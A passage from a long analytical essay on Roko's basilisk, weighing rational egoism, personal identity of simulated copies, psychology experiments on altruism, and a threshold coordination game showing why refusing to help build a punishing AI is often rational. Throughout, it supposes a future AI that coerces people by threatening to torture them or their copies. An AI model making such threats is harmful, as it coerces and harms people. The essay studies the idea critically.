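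She can reply that the two cases differ because a person who saves for her old age gets something back, unlike a person who sacrifices herself for a stranger. This is a good reply for anyone who already thinks compensation is what matters, but it doesn't explain why compensation should matter. *Parfit's P* quotes Parfit's conclusion that we should "accept the Critical Present-aim Theory", on which reasons depend on a person's present desires and values, as long as these are not themselves irrational. On that theory, someone who now cares about other refusers can rationally act on that concern, and someone who doesn't now care about a punishment centuries away may have no reason to help build the AI.

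In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel compared caring about other people with caring about one's own future. Someone who will need Italian next year has a reason to start learning it today, even if she doesn't feel like it, because next year is as real as this one. She can also see herself as one person among others who are equally real. When someone hurts her, she resents it as well as wishing he would stop, because she thinks her pain gives him a reason to stop. If it does, other people's pain also gives her a reason to act.

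An egoist can avoid this problem by giving up the resentment. She can want the other person to stop while admitting that he has no reason to, unless stopping would benefit him. This is consistent, but it means that an egoist who fears the punishing AI can object to it only by saying that she would rather not be punished.

Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons must be reasons for everyone. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he kept a narrower claim, that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. I have a reason to relieve my own pain because of how bad it feels, and other people's pain feels bad in the same way. The narrower claim is enough here because the AI threatens people with pain. Egoists would have to hold the strange view that pain gives a reason only to the person who feels it.

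Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that natural selection would make people believe in egoism whether or not it was true, so finding it convincing is no evidence for it. However, evolution seems more likely to favour people who sacrifice themselves for their families, and egoists reject such sacrifices unless the person making them benefits. Natural selection would also favour believing that pain is bad, and few critics of egoism want to give up that belief.

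In the encyclopedia's article on egoism, the philosopher Robert Shaver concludes that none of these objections is decisive. But in *Rational egoism* (2009), he finds no convincing argument for either egoism or the instrumental theory. A defender of the basilisk needs rational egoism to be true to show that refusing is irrational, so the lack of a decisive objection is not enough to support premise 4.

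### Whether fear for a copy is self-interest

Even if rational egoism is true, an agent who will die before the AI exists has a selfish reason to help build it only if harm to a simulated copy of her counts as harm to her.

Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he reports that some people consider this a fast way of travelling, while others think the traveller dies and a mere replica wakes up. The perfect likeness doesn't settle which view is right, because two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls.

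Parfit also considered what would happen if surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different body. Both of the resulting people would have her memories, character and goals. They can't both be her, because they are two people who go on to lead different lives. Yet it seems reasonable for her to care about each of them much as she would about her own future. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity rather than identity.

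In another version of the story, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth. He talks to his replica and learns that he himself is about to die. Parfit (1987), in *Response*, thought the traveller should regard this prospect as "about as good as ordinary survival", since the replica will carry on his life. By the same reasoning, someone who expects an accurate replica of herself to wake up in a torture chamber faces a prospect about as bad as ordinary torture.

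So Parfit's view can support the fear, but it weakens premise 4. Parfit argued in 1971 that people find self-interest more rationally compelling than any moral principle because they believe personal identity has a special nature. Someone who fears for the copy because of its memories and character no longer relies on that belief. How much reason she has to fear for the copy also depends on how closely it is connected with her. If an AI worked from a few surviving records, the connection would be loose and she would have less reason to fear. Critics of Parfit reply that continuity may be enough to justify special concern without many direct connections, as when an old woman has forgotten her childhood. But a copy built from so few records would lack much of that continuity too.

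By contrast, Bernard Williams pointed out in *The Self and the Future* (1970) that someone who expects to be tortured tomorrow would hardly be comforted to hear that her torturers will first erase her memories and change her character. If fear for oneself depends on the body in this way, a threat to a computer simulation of her gives her no reason to fear for herself, and her concern for the copy would be concern for somebody else.

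In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Anomaly (2008) criticises Kantian philosophers who think people have practical reasons to disregard Parfit's theory of identity when deciding what to do, even if the theory is right. One such reason is that a person has to plan and act as a single agent over time. Even if this is a good reason, it doesn't give her any special reason to identify with a simulation whose actions she will never direct.

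She can keep both the fear and her egoism if, like Yudkowsky, she believes that an accurate copy of her is her. The AI could run a thousand copies at once, so she would have to think of herself as something like a song, which is the same song in every performance. That position is coherent, but it adds another contested claim to those the argument depends on.

### Giving weight to other refusers

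Rejecting premise 4 changes the calculation even for someone who cares very little about strangers. Suppose *n* other people refuse, each faces the same harm *H*, and she gives a loss to one of them *w* times the weight of the same loss to herself. An egoist has a *w* of zero, and an impartial person has a *w* of one. Suppose also that helpers are perfectly safe, so *e* is zero, which makes the case for helping as strong as possible.

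If she refuses, she counts *prH* for herself and *wnprH* for the others. If she helps, she pays *c*, but the chance that the AI exists rises by *d*, so the others now count for *wn*(*p* + *d*)*rH*. Most of the danger to the others is the same either way and cancels out. Helping pays only if

*rH*(*p* − *wnd*) > *c*.

Suppose *p* is still one in 100, *r* is one in 1,000 and *c* is 100. Suppose also that there are 100 million other refusers, and that her help raises the chance that the AI exists by only one in 100 million. Then *nd* is 1, and the table shows how severe the threat must be for helping to be better than refusing.

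| Weight on each other refuser (*w*) | Helping pays if *H* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | about 11 million |
| 0.005 | 20 million |
| 0.009 | 100 million |
| 0.0099 | 1 billion |
| 0.01 or more | never |

By helping, she removes her own one-in-100,000 chance of punishment but slightly raises every other refuser's risk, adding an expected 0.001 victims in total. The expected harm to others is 100 times the harm she avoids, so she can justify helping only if she cares about each of them less than a hundredth as much as about herself. Making the threat worse or more credible doesn't change this, because *H* and *r* affect both harms in the same proportion.

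The limit, *p*/(*nd*), depends heavily on the other figures. If an engineer's work raises the chance by one in 10,000, any *w* above one in a million makes her refuse. But if there are only 1,000 other refusers and her work raises it by one in 100 million, she would have to care about each of them 1,000 times as much as about herself to refuse.

A *d* of one in 100 million is also slightly too high for the average member of such a large group. If each of 100 million people added that much, the chance that the AI exists would rise from 1% to 101%, which is impossible. If all of them together could instead raise it from 1% to 10%, the average person's *d* would be nine in 10 billion, and refusal would be right at every *H* if *w* is at least one-ninth. More generally, if everyone's help counts equally, an impartial person should refuse whatever the threat as long as the other refusers could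 together at least double the chance that the AI exists by helping.

The weight an agent gives to other people's suffering needn't come from sympathy. An egoist who is distressed by their suffering can count her distress as a harm to herself, but most of the punishment may happen after she dies, when it can't distress her. Through commitment, in Sen's sense, an agent can also give weight to suffering that happens after her death.

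Doubts about personal identity lower the limit further. If the AI can punish only a copy of her, and she cares about the copy half as much as about herself, the danger to her counts half as much, while the danger to others counts the same as before. In the example, refusal is then right at every *H* if *w* is at least 0.005. She has no similar reason to discount the other refusers' copies, because a simulation that can suffer is somebody who suffers, whether or not it is the same person as the original.

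Concern for others doesn't protect an agent from every threat. If the AI would torture strangers unless she personally helped, an altruist would have a reason to give in that an egoist would lack. In Roko's story, though, the AI punishes people for their own refusal, and her help only makes their punishment more likely.

### When the AI would also do good

Roko's AI was supposed to save lives on an enormous scale, which gives an altruist a reason to help that an egoist lacks. Let *B* be the total benefit it would bring to other people, in the same units as *H*. Helping now pays if

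*rH*(*p* − *wnd*) + *wdB* > *c*.

The new term contains neither *r* nor *H*, so it would be just as large if the AI threatened nobody. For someone with a *w* of 0.02, in the example with 100 million other refusers, helping to build an AI that made no threat would be worth its cost if the AI brought a total benefit of 500 billion, or about 63 for each of eight billion people. If the AI also threatens refusers with a harm of 1 billion, it is a much worse thing for her to build, because the total benefit must then be about 50 trillion, or roughly 6,300 each, for helping to be worth its cost.

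A defender of the AI could answer that the threat attracts other helpers, so the benefit arrives sooner. If that were true, a utilitarian might have a reason to want the AI to make the threat. But the threat's effect on other people gives no further reason to help to someone who already wants to bring about the benefit. She would do better to work on an AI that brings the same benefit without punishing anyone, which is close to what Roko proposed.

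## Whether people accept personal risk for the good of others

Roko complained that a senior member of the Singularity Institute had criticised him for being unwilling, even in theory, to suffer torture for the cause. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, replied that Roko probably meant some conversations they had while sharing lodgings in Oxford. They had invented dilemmas to find out what each of them really cared about, weighing very long lives full of discovery, health and status against pain, humiliation and the risk of death. Neither was keen to make a huge sacrifice for a tiny chance of doing enormous good. Shulman had criticised Roko for talking as if saving the world was his main motive when other motives so easily overcame it.

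Someone who cares even a little about strangers' suffering can have a reason to refuse to help the punishing AI. Shulman thought that how much people actually care depended on the kind of sacrifice they faced.

### Certain harm and small risks

Shulman thought almost nobody would accept serious harm for certain in exchange for a small chance of helping distant people. But many, he thought, would take a job in a poor country where one aid worker in 10,000 is raped or killed, though they would refuse if the attack were certain, even if the job did 10,000 times as much good. Another commenter pointed out that staying at home is dangerous too, so only the increase in risk should count. Shulman added that he had driven and flown thousands of kilometres for his work on existential risk, which slightly raised his chance of dying in a crash.

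Someone who valued strangers' welfare at a constant rate could not accept one of these offers and refuse the other. Let *H* be the harm of the attack, *B* the good the aid worker does, and *w* the weight she gives that good. The risk is worth taking if *wB* is more than *H*/10,000. The certain attack is worth accepting if 10,000*wB* is more than *H*, which is the same condition.

Shulman suggested that people react differently to an immediate certainty than to a future probability. He also described his own altruism as one term in a bounded utility function, so each additional amount of good counts for less. Suppose no amount of good to strangers is worth more to an aid worker than a tenth of *H*. She will never accept the certain attack, but she may well accept the risk, because a tenth of *H* is still 1,000 times the expected harm from it.

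On the figures used earlier, a refuser has a one-in-100,000 chance of punishment, so her position is closer to the aid worker's than to a martyr's. If she gives the other refusers' welfare a constant weight, a worse punishment increases the potential harm to her and to them in the same proportion, so it cannot change her choice. But if her concern for them levels off while her fear for herself keeps growing, a severe enough threat will eventually make her help.

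### Giving up money

Money is the easiest sacrifice to study. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person a sum to divide with a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis pooled more than 600 versions of the game from 129 papers. The people dividing the money gave away about 28% of it on average. Roughly 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

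These results are also evidence against a constant weight. Each dollar a dictator gives away brings the recipient a dollar, so a dictator who always valued the recipient's money less than their own would keep all of it, and one who always valued it more would give it all away. Most dictators who give anything give only part of the money, as if they were following a norm about fair shares.

Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated Engel's analysis and confirmed most of it. Engel had found no significant effect from letting dictators also take money from the other person, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option clearly lowers giving. This matters for the basilisk because a helper makes herself safer by putting other people in more danger, which is closer to taking money than to keeping it. People seem to judge their own generosity partly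 by the worst thing they could have done, so someone who could have worked full time for the AI might see a small donation to it as restraint.

A refuser may care a great deal about what others are doing, but in a dictator game nobody else's choice matters. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) studied how people respond to others' contributions. Their subjects were 44 students in Zurich, none of them economists, who played once and anonymously in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project gave each member of the group 0.4 tokens, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token while the other three gained 1.2 between them. The students also filled in a table showing what they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The table set the real contribution of one member of each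 group, chosen by a die roll.

Suppose three members give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, and the fourth responds to their average of 6 by giving 5. She ends up with 24.2 tokens instead of the 27.2 she would have had if she had given nothing, so her contribution leaves her 3 tokens worse off and the others 6 better off in total. A purely selfish player would enter zero in every row of the table, and 13 of the 44 students did. Half of the 44 gave more when the others gave more, although usually a little less than the others' average. Another six matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more.

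Fischbacher and colleagues used this pattern to explain why contributions usually fall when people play the game repeatedly. Some people give nothing regardless of what others give, and most of the rest try to give slightly less than the average, so the average keeps dropping. FORRT's replication record, *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, lists one replication, a 2009 study in Russia by Herrmann and Thöni. They found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different distribution of the other types.

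*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, a more recent and larger experiment, doubled the return on each token from 0.4 to 0.8, which cut the contributor's own loss from 0.6 to 0.2. Contributions did not rise, and the estimated change was a fall of 0.7 percentage points, give or take about six points. If people gave because they wanted to do good efficiently, they would have given more when each token did more good. Players also did not expect one another to give more, which may be why they gave no more themselves.

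So a typical person does give something up for strangers, but how much she gives depends more on what she expects others to do than on how much good it does. She might therefore do whatever she expects others to do, whether that is helping to build the AI or refusing, without changing her opinion of the threat.

### Taking pain and inflicting it

When people have to divide a loss instead of a gain, they divide it in similar proportions whether they lose money, lose time or suffer physical pain. This suggests that the willingness to share in these games, where the stakes are a few dollars, may extend to pain.

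In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether people would take electric shocks in someone else's place. Forty-four female students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving shocks and finding them very hard to bear. Some had read a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine shared their values, which was meant to increase their empathy. Some expected to watch only the first two of ten rounds, so they could soon leave, and the others expected to watch all ten. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Elaine was an actress on videotape, and nobody received the remaining shocks.

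| | Free to leave soon | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed unlike them** | 18% took her place | 64% |
| **Elaine seemed like them** | 91% | 82% |

Each group had only 11 members, so the 18% is two people. Still, 28 of the 44 agreed to take certain pain for a stranger, more than one might expect from Shulman's remark. However, the pain was mild, and the benefit to Elaine was also certain. In a 1983 experiment, Batson and different colleagues made clear that the shocks would really hurt. Participants who felt strong empathy then behaved much like everyone else and tended to leave if they could.

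Someone who helps build the AI gains something for herself and raises other people's risk of pain, rather than taking on pain for them. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) tested a choice with this structure in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*. Participants chose between options that combined different sums of money with different numbers of painful shocks. The money was always theirs, but the shocks went to them in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. In some trials they could pay to reduce the number of shocks, and in others they could profit by increasing it.

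*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* reports that most people gave up more money to reduce the stranger's pain than to reduce their own. The model that best fitted their choices used separate measures of how much they minded harming themselves and how much they minded harming others. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone needs 20 pence to accept an extra shock herself but 30 pence to let a stranger receive one. She then gives a stranger's shock one and a half times the weight of her own. In the earlier example, a weight of one-hundredth was enough to make refusing right however severe the threat was.

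Volz, Welborn, Gobel and colleagues (2017) replicated this result in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* and added a case that Crockett's group had not tested, in which someone else received the money. Participants were still willing to give up money to spare a stranger pain, but they were very reluctant to take shocks themselves so that a stranger could profit. Volz and colleagues called this pattern "egoistically biased altruism".

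In Roko's version of the basilisk, donors had to make sacrifices to benefit other people, and the evidence suggests that most people resist this. In the popular version, a refuser declines to protect herself by endangering others, and people seem much more willing to make that choice. The experiments don't match her situation exactly, because participants stood to miss a gain, while a refuser fears a terrible loss, and that fear may well have a stronger effect.

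### What people say and what they do

Nearly all opinions about the basilisk concern an imaginary choice, and people may not do what they say they would. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) measured this difference in *What we say and what we do*. They gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Paying £1 cancelled a shock, and paying less made it weaker. A random draw at the end would multiply any remaining money by up to ten, so a participant who paid nothing could go home with £200. The participants had met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched a hand flinch on a screen at each shock. In fact, the volunteer was working with the researchers and the videos were prerecorded.

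On average, participants kept £12.52, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average. Before the experiment, the researchers asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% thought participants would be kinder when the shocks were real.

The gap is large, but the difference in format exaggerates it. The people who read the description made one decision, whether to keep the £20 or spend it all to stop the shocks. The reported figures are consistent with two of the 26 keeping everything and 24 keeping nothing. The others made 20 decisions and could choose any amount each time. Someone who sincerely prefers spending it all to keeping it all might still choose an amount in between. When FeldmanHall and colleagues gave other participants fuller descriptions in a second study, the imagined choices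 moved step by step towards the real ones.

The real choices were also less selfish than they look. Participants spent £7.48 on average, which would have been worth about £41 to them if every multiplier from one to ten was equally likely. The results don't contradict Crockett's either, because FeldmanHall's participants never had to choose between money and their own pain. They might have kept even more of the money if the shocks had been theirs.

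*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports the same pattern in an online version of Crockett's task, where the shocks were imaginary. People chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when a stranger would have received the shocks, and in 37% when they would have received them themselves. So people mind hurting a stranger at least as much as being hurt, but they will still do it for money more often than not. Someone who says she would never help a torturer to save herself may be wrong about what she would do, even if she is sincere.

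### Accepting danger

No ethics committee would let researchers expose volunteers to serious danger, so the evidence about how people act in danger comes from outside the laboratory. People who hid Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe risked their own lives, and often their families' lives, for months or years. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed more than 400 rescuers and over 100 people who had lived in the same countries but had not rescued anyone. *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000), by Federico Varese and Meir Yaish, uses these interviews to examine how much a direct request for help affected whether people became rescuers.

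About two-thirds of the rescuers started helping because someone asked them to, and nearly everyone who was asked agreed. Varese and Yaish concluded that many people who did nothing might have helped if asked, and that rescuers differed from others partly because of circumstances rather than character.

That conclusion needs some caution. Someone in hiding would have approached those she trusted most, so the people asked were probably already more willing than average. People who turned a fugitive away also had good reason not to mention it in an interview. The sample consisted mainly of known rescuers, so it cannot show how common rescue was. Rescuers were in fact a very small part of the population. The interviews do show that some ordinary people accepted a considerable risk of death for others, often for strangers.

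Living kidney donors accept a smaller, measurable risk. Between 2013 and 2022, fewer than one donor in 10,000 in the United States died within 90 days of the operation, compared with about three in 10,000 in earlier decades. An earlier American study estimated a donor's lifetime risk of kidney failure at about 90 in 10,000, compared with 14 in 10,000 for equally healthy people who had kept both kidneys. Every donor also goes through surgery, pain and weeks of recovery. Most donors give to a relative or friend, but each year a few hundred Americans give a kidney to someone they have never met.

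These donors fit Shulman's distinction well. They accept a certain but moderate harm and a small risk of serious harm, and a stranger gets a large and likely benefit. A refuser's one-in-100,000 chance of punishment is about a tenth of a donor's chance of dying from the operation, although the punishment may be far worse than death. The good her refusal does is also much less visible, because it makes a disaster slightly less likely and nobody can identify a person she saved.

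A few hundred donors a year out of more than 250 million adults is one or two in a million, and they may be unusual people. Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 20 who had not. The donors tended to have a larger right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in recognising fear, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. With so few participants, the result is tentative. Most people have never been asked to donate a kidney to a stranger, so we can't tell from the low number how many would refuse.

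Concern for others also depends on who they are. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* describes studies in which people judged imaginary cases. Spanish participants approved of someone giving up their own life to save other Spaniards, but approved less if the people saved were Americans. People who identified strongly with their group were more willing to sacrifice themselves for its members. Others who refused to help build the AI would be strangers spread across the world and perhaps across centuries, but the threat they share could help turn them into a group.

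### Whether the motive is really unselfish

A psychological egoist can accept that all of this behaviour occurs but deny that it is unselfish. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) quotes La Rochefoucauld's claim that in even the most disinterested love, self-love "always proposes to be the gainer some way or other." The gain may be praise, a good opinion of oneself (which economists call a warm glow), escape from guilt, or relief from the distress of watching someone suffer.

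Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, made the question testable by asking which goal is ultimate, meaning that a person wants it for itself rather than as a means to something else. In their example, Suzie is suddenly attentive to her rich colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or only wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Her choice once she could go without Frank showed that the concert was her ultimate goal.

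Reaching any goal may bring pleasure, so Batson and Shaw reject the common objection that people who are pleased when they succeed in helping others must have been seeking pleasure. They also refuse to treat the size of a rescuer's sacrifice as proof of altruism, because the rewards of heroism can grow with the sacrifice.

In the experiment with Elaine, leaving is the equivalent of the concert tickets. People who only want to stop feeling distressed can do so by walking out, so they should help less when leaving is easy. Among participants with little empathy, the share who helped fell from 64% to 18% when leaving was easy. Those with more empathy helped about as often either way, which suggests that they wanted Elaine's suffering to stop and not just their own. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that later experiments tested the other egoist explanations in the same way. Researchers changed the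 situation so that helping was no longer the best way to escape blame or win a reward, then checked whether people with strong empathy still helped.

Reputation explains some generosity. When Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues arranged a dictator game so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, giving fell by about half but did not stop. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy found that telling dictators the recipient's family name raised giving from 18% to 27%, although this did nothing for the dictator's own reputation. In FeldmanHall's experiment, people who felt watched did not give significantly more, but only 15 participants answered that question.

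The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues raised a subtler objection in 1997. They argued that empathy makes people see something of themselves in the other person, so helping her is no longer clearly helping somebody else. When they took this sense of oneness into account, empathy no longer predicted helping. Batson and his colleagues disputed both the measurements and the conclusion. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a self, so more experiments may not settle it. Cialdini's objection is a weak defence of premise 4, because an agent who sees other refusers as part of herself will count their punishment as her own loss.

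Batson never claimed that people usually help out of altruism. In an online discussion for the National Humanities Center (2009), he agreed that much helping is clearly not altruistic and that the spontaneous help given by small children and chimpanzees probably does not come from empathy.

The egoist explanations matter because different motives can lead to different behaviour. Someone who would feel guilty about helping a torturer has one more reason to refuse, even if that reason is selfish. But a helper of the punishing AI would almost never see its victims. Like the participants in Batson's experiment who could leave, she could stop thinking about the other refusers, and she would have no questionnaire showing that they are like her. Two of the 11 participants in that position took Elaine's place. They had to accept shocks that were certain, whereas a refuser accepts only a risk, so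 the comparison may understate people's willingness to refuse. It still suggests that distress at other people's pain is a poor basis for refusing, because distance removes it so easily.

People can refuse on principle, whether or not they feel for the victims. Batson and Shaw allow for motives that are neither altruistic nor egoistic, such as wanting to uphold a principle of justice. Someone who thinks it wrong to protect herself by making others suffer can refuse for that reason, without picturing any of them.

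### How selfish people think others are

People may judge one another's motives less accurately than their own. In a 1998 study by Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner, students said whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for $15. Payment raised the share who agreed from 63% to 73%. When students predicted their fellow students' answers, they expected about a third to agree without payment and 62% to agree for $15. The increase they expected was nearly three times the actual one.

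Miller argued that people learn to treat self-interest as the normal and sensible motive. They then expect it in others, and they either become reluctant to act against their own interest or invent a selfish explanation for something they did out of kindness. If he is right, people look after themselves partly because they assume everyone else will, and their behaviour then seems to confirm that assumption.

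FeldmanHall's survey appears to show the opposite mistake, since most respondents expected real participants to be kinder than they were. But the two studies made different comparisons. Miller and Ratner compared predictions with what students said they would do. If many of the students who said they would give blood would not have turned up, the predictions may have been closer to the truth than the students' own answers. FeldmanHall's respondents compared a real choice with an imaginary one, and were not asked how selfish people are in general. People may therefore underestimate how much they and others would give in to temptation, and still exaggerate how much self-interest shapes what others think and want.

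In the case of the basilisk, someone who thinks that everyone else is selfish will wrongly expect them all to help the AI once they are frightened. Relying instead on what people say when nothing is at stake will lead someone to expect too many refusals.

### People who met the argument itself

None of this research involved the punishing AI. There are only a few anecdotes about people who took the argument seriously. Roko is the only source for the nightmares at the Singularity Institute, and the colleague who had them wished to remain anonymous. Yudkowsky said he deleted the post partly because it might cause more nightmares. In 2014 he wrote that, so far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it", but he meant that no future AI had acquired a reason to hurt anyone, not that nobody had suffered from worry.

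An article in Slate that year said that at least some of the forum's members believed everything the threat required. LessWrong objects that neither Slate nor the other outlets that repeated the claim offered any evidence except the deletion and the ban. It quotes Gwern, a prolific member, as writing that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". Gwern found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they knew no such people and were talking to members who weren't. A long-standing member is in a better position to judge than a journalist, but people ashamed of a fear may not mention it, especially on a forum that has banned the subject.

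A more serious case became more widely known in 2025, when the New York Times reported on Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a small group known as the Zizians. According to the newspaper, LaSota was preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota's blog described coming to believe that all hostile AIs would act together to torture people endlessly for continuing to try to save the world. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to LessWrong, told the newspaper that believing AI will bring either utopia or universal death already creates some of the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

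LaSota feared that hostile machines would punish people for trying to save the world, which is almost the reverse of the threat in the popular version. Giving in would have meant abandoning an effort to help others. The threat resembles that of the third AI in the many-gods table, which punishes people for acting rather than for failing to act. One case cannot show how such a belief usually affects people, and those already inclined to extreme ideas may be more likely to adopt it. As these accounts describe them, neither LaSota nor Roko's colleague responded to the fear by going to work for the machine that threatened them.

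## The threat as a game among many people

The selfish calculation used a fixed number for *p*, the chance that someone builds the punishing AI if a given person refuses. But if the AI needs human builders, *p* depends on how many other people help. Each of them is also trying to guess how many others will help, so their choices form a game.

### A game with a threshold

Suppose *N* purely selfish people know of the threat, and each decides whether to help without knowing what the others have decided. The AI is built only if at least *k* of them help. Each helper loses *c*. If the AI is built, it spares the helpers, and each refuser has an expected loss of *L*, which is *rH* in the earlier notation. *L* is larger than *c*, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to help. Like the earlier model, this one is only an illustration.

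| Number of other people who help | Her loss if she helps | Her loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *k* − 1 | *c* | 0 |
| Exactly *k* − 1 | *c* | 0 |
| *k* or more | *c* | *L* |

If fewer than *k* − 1 others help, the AI won't exist whatever she does. If exactly *k* − 1 others help, her help would bring it into existence. The AI would spare her, but she would have given up *c* for protection from a danger she had just created. Helping is better for her only if at least *k* others help, because then the AI will exist even without her help.

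The game has two equilibria in which everyone is sure what to do. If everyone refuses, nobody gains by becoming the only helper, whatever the value of *k*. If everyone helps, nobody gains by becoming the only refuser, as long as *k* is smaller than *N*. When *k* equals *N*, a single refuser can prevent the AI, so helping is never the better choice. It is not an equilibrium for some people to definitely help and the rest to definitely refuse, because the refusers would rather have helped if the AI exists, and the helpers have wasted *c* if it doesn't.

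Everyone prefers the equilibrium in which all refuse, because then nobody loses anything. When all help, the AI has nobody to punish, but each person has lost *c* to avoid a danger that would not exist if they had all refused.

Game theorists call this a coordination game because it has several equilibria and each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk* discusses a prisoner's dilemma between a person and the AI, not one among the people the AI threatens.

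So even if premise 4 is true and everyone is selfish, a person has reason to help only if they also believe that enough other people will build the AI.

### How sure of the others a refuser has to be

Let *N* = 100, *k* = 10, *c* = 1 and *L* = 20. An agent who helps loses 1, and one who refuses expects to lose 20 multiplied by the chance that at least ten others help. Helping is therefore better for the agent once that chance is above *c*/*L*, or 5%.

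She can reach 5% and still think the project will probably fail. Suppose she thinks each of the other 99 people has the same chance of helping, independently of the rest.

| Chance that each other person helps | Chance that at least ten help | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7% | 15% | 3.1 | 1 |
| 10% | 54% | 10.7 | 1 |

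The tipping point is about 5.6%. At that level she expects only five or six of the ten helpers the AI needs, but the risk that there will be ten is enough to make her join them. People frightened by the same story wouldn't choose independently. If the other 99 would either all help or all refuse, a 3% chance that they help means a 3% chance that the AI exists, compared with 0.1% if they chose independently.

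A larger punishment makes refusal less stable. If *L* is 2,000, helping is in a person's interest once the chance of ten other helpers is above 0.05%, so even the 3% in the first row is enough. But no punishment is large enough to remove the equilibrium in which everyone refuses, because someone who is certain that the others will refuse multiplies *L* by zero.

The forum post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* considers whether the argument may already have "ensnared" some people. In this game, a rumour that it has could lead others to help build the AI. A person who thinks the others were foolish to be frightened still has a selfish reason to join them if she expects them to succeed and the AI to punish her for refusing.

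Concern for other people changes the calculation when the number of helpers is likely to be close to the threshold. In the 7% row, there is about a 10% chance that exactly nine others help. Her help would then create the AI and expose 90 refusers to a loss of 20 each. She should therefore refuse if she weighs each of their losses at a little more than one-hundredth of her own. But if she is sure that all the others will help, this concern makes no difference, because the AI will exist anyway and will punish none of them, so even an altruist may help purely to protect herself.

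In this example, if ten people help, the others will want to help too. Once everyone is helping, 91 people would have to refuse together to prevent the AI from being built.

### When some people will build it anyway

Some people might help whatever the others do, because they expect to profit or because the work interests them. If seven of the 100 are like this, the other 93 play the same game with a threshold of three. Each of them then does better by helping once she thinks that every other undecided person has about a 0.9% chance of helping, instead of 5.6%. If there are ten determined builders, the AI will exist whatever the rest do. Everyone else then does better by helping, and refusing together is no longer an equilibrium. Premise 1 is true of the undecided people as a group, as well as of each one individually, only in this case.

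Wages can have this effect without any threat. Someone whose pay is worth more to her than what she gives up to do the work gains by helping even if the project fails. But the profit motive doesn't give people a reason to make the AI punish those who refused, and an engineer who works on an AI that won't punish them is not a helper in this game. Evidence that many people will build powerful AI is therefore not evidence that *k* people will help build one that carries out the threat.

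People can also expect one another to go ahead without good reason. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes two neighbours who share a house and like candles. The house may be so flammable that a single lit candle would burn it down with everything they own. Neither would light one if they lived there alone. But if one neighbour is going to light candles, the other may as well enjoy some too, since a flammable house will burn down anyway. Both lighting candles is an equilibrium, and so is neither lighting any.

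Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the first equilibrium, and his best explanation is habit. Perhaps the neighbours had always lit tiny, harmless candles and kept expecting each other to light candles when the shops had only large ones. He was writing about AI developers deciding whether to let AI systems design their own successors, and suggested that they too may be used to everyone pushing ahead. People have no habit of building machines that torture people, so the worse equilibrium would have to arise in some other way.

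### When the AI rewards its builders

"All refuse" is still an equilibrium if the AI rewards its builders as well as punishing refusers, so the game does not become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each helper receives *R* once the AI exists. If *k* is ten and nobody else helps, a helper loses *c* and gets no reward, however large *R* is.

The reward gives the tenth helper a reason to complete the group, which she didn't have before, because she now gains *R* − *c* by doing so. With *R* at 5, a 4% chance that ten others help is enough to make helping worthwhile, instead of 5%. But if everyone helps, each person ends up better off by 4, so a selfish group would be glad to build the AI and has no dilemma.

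For helping to be the best choice whatever the others do, one builder must be enough and *R* must be larger than *c*. Even then, everyone gains if everyone helps, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. For it to be one, everyone would have to be worse off when all help than when all refuse, so the AI would also have to do some damage to the helpers.

Let *D* be the damage that the AI does to each person, including helpers, just by existing. If *D* is larger than *R* − *c*, a person who would be the only builder loses by building it, so whether helping is the best choice depends on what the others do. If *D* is smaller, everyone is better off with the AI than without it. The game is not a prisoner's dilemma in either case. It can be one only if the damage grows with the number of builders.

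Conitzer makes the same distinction with two players, each of whom gains 1 by going ahead with a risky project. In one version, each project that goes ahead adds *r* to both players' expected damage. In the other, a second project adds no danger, because the technology is either disastrous or not, regardless of how many projects use it.

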